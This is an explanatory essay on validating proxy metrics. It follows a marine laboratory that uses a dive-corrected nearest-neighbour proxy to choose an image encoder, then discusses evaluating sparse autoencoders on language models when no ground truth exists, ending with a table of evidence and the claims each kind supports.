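A marine laboratory has 2 million unlabelled photographs of the seabed, and its technicians want a search tool that takes one photograph and finds others of the same species. The laboratory has to choose one of 20 public encoders, which it will use without further training. The tool will compare the encoder's vectors by cosine similarity. The target metric is the share of the first ten results that show the right species.

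Only a specialist can check the results, and checking 200 searches with each of the 20 encoders would take 40,000 judgements. The laboratory has 600 labelled photographs, 20 for each of 30 species. As a proxy, it considers measuring how often a labelled photograph's nearest neighbour belongs to the same species. A neighbour chosen at random would match about 3% of the time.

The encoders score between 48% and 71%, and an untrained encoder scores 22%. A second null, a vector that records only which dive a photograph came from, scores 66%. Divers often photograph the same animal several times on one dive, so an encoder can score well by recognising the water colour and the camera.

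The laboratory changes the proxy so that a neighbour from the same dive doesn't count. The dive-only vector drops to 3%, the untrained encoder to 9% and the 20 candidates to between 31% and 58%. A perfect vector, which records only the species, scores 100% because every species appears on more than one dive.

The top three encoders score 58%, 56% and 55%, and the fourth scores 49%. Resampling whole dives gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for the difference between two encoders, so only gaps of at least 3.5 points are credible. The proxy can separate the top three from the rest but can't rank those three against each other. Using ten neighbours instead of one gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A simple colour histogram scores 14%.

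Next, the specialist checks 50 searches with each of eight encoders: the three the proxy ranks highest, the largest, and four others drawn at random. The top three average 52% correct results, the largest gets 44%, and the random four average 41%. Choosing by the proxy therefore works better than choosing at random or taking the largest model.

Across the eight encoders, the proxy and target have a rank correlation of 0.83. With so few encoders, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.97. The 0.83 is probably also somewhat too high for the whole pool, because the laboratory deliberately included the top scorers, which widens the range of scores. The laboratory only needs a shortlist, and even a correlation of 0.31 would make the proxy better than drawing three encoders at random. These uncertainties would be a serious problem if the laboratory intended to install the top scorer without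 further testing.

The specialist then checks another 150 searches with each of the top three. The encoder that ranked third on the proxy gets 57% of results right, and the other two get 51% and 49%, so the laboratory installs the third-ranked one. The process took 8,500 judgements, about a fifth of what a full test would have needed.

The laboratory can say that this encoder was the best of three finalists for finding species in its own photographs. It has no evidence about outlining or counting animals, and it would need a new check for photographs from a new camera or another sea.

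### When there is no ground truth

The laboratory could measure its target if it committed the resources, but there is no way to measure whether a sparse autoencoder has found a language model's real features. Four of the eight checks change in that case.

When the target can't be measured, the evaluator can't check how closely the proxy tracks it. Testing the proxy on a perfect representation is possible only with synthetic data. The evaluator also can't check whether the proxy ranks representations correctly, only whether runs and scores agree with one another. Selecting representations by one score can show whether other scores rise with it, but not whether the target does. The checks on nulls, noise, arbitrary settings and simple baselines still work, although the baseline comparison needs a task such as detecting harmful requests.

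A failed check is still informative in this situation. A score that can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one is a bad measure of learned features, whatever the real features are. Passing is weaker evidence. Chanin acknowledges that even the scores that pass the audit may be wrong on real language models, because they may have biases that nobody can detect without the ground truth.

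The best available substitute is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl describe. If a latent corresponds to a feature, it should fire on the right texts, changing it should change the model's answers in the expected way, and it should also appear in an independent training run. Because these tests use different methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among three versions of a probing score.

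Cronbach and Meehl also show that a crude first measure can lead to a better one. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. Human judgement became only a minor check on the readings. Interpretability has no comparable theory yet, so the strength of a claim has to depend on which evidence is available.

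| Evidence | Strongest reasonable claim |
|---|---|
| The score beats its null by more than the noise | Training changes what the score measures |
| The score also follows the truth on synthetic data | The score follows the recovery of features that have the structure built into those data |
| The score also follows known properties in a real model, such as the pieces on a chessboard | The score follows the recovery of those properties in that model |
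| The autoencoder beats simple methods on a task | The autoencoder is useful for that task |
| Different methods and training runs agree on a latent, and editing it has the predicted effect | The latent is a good candidate for something the model uses |
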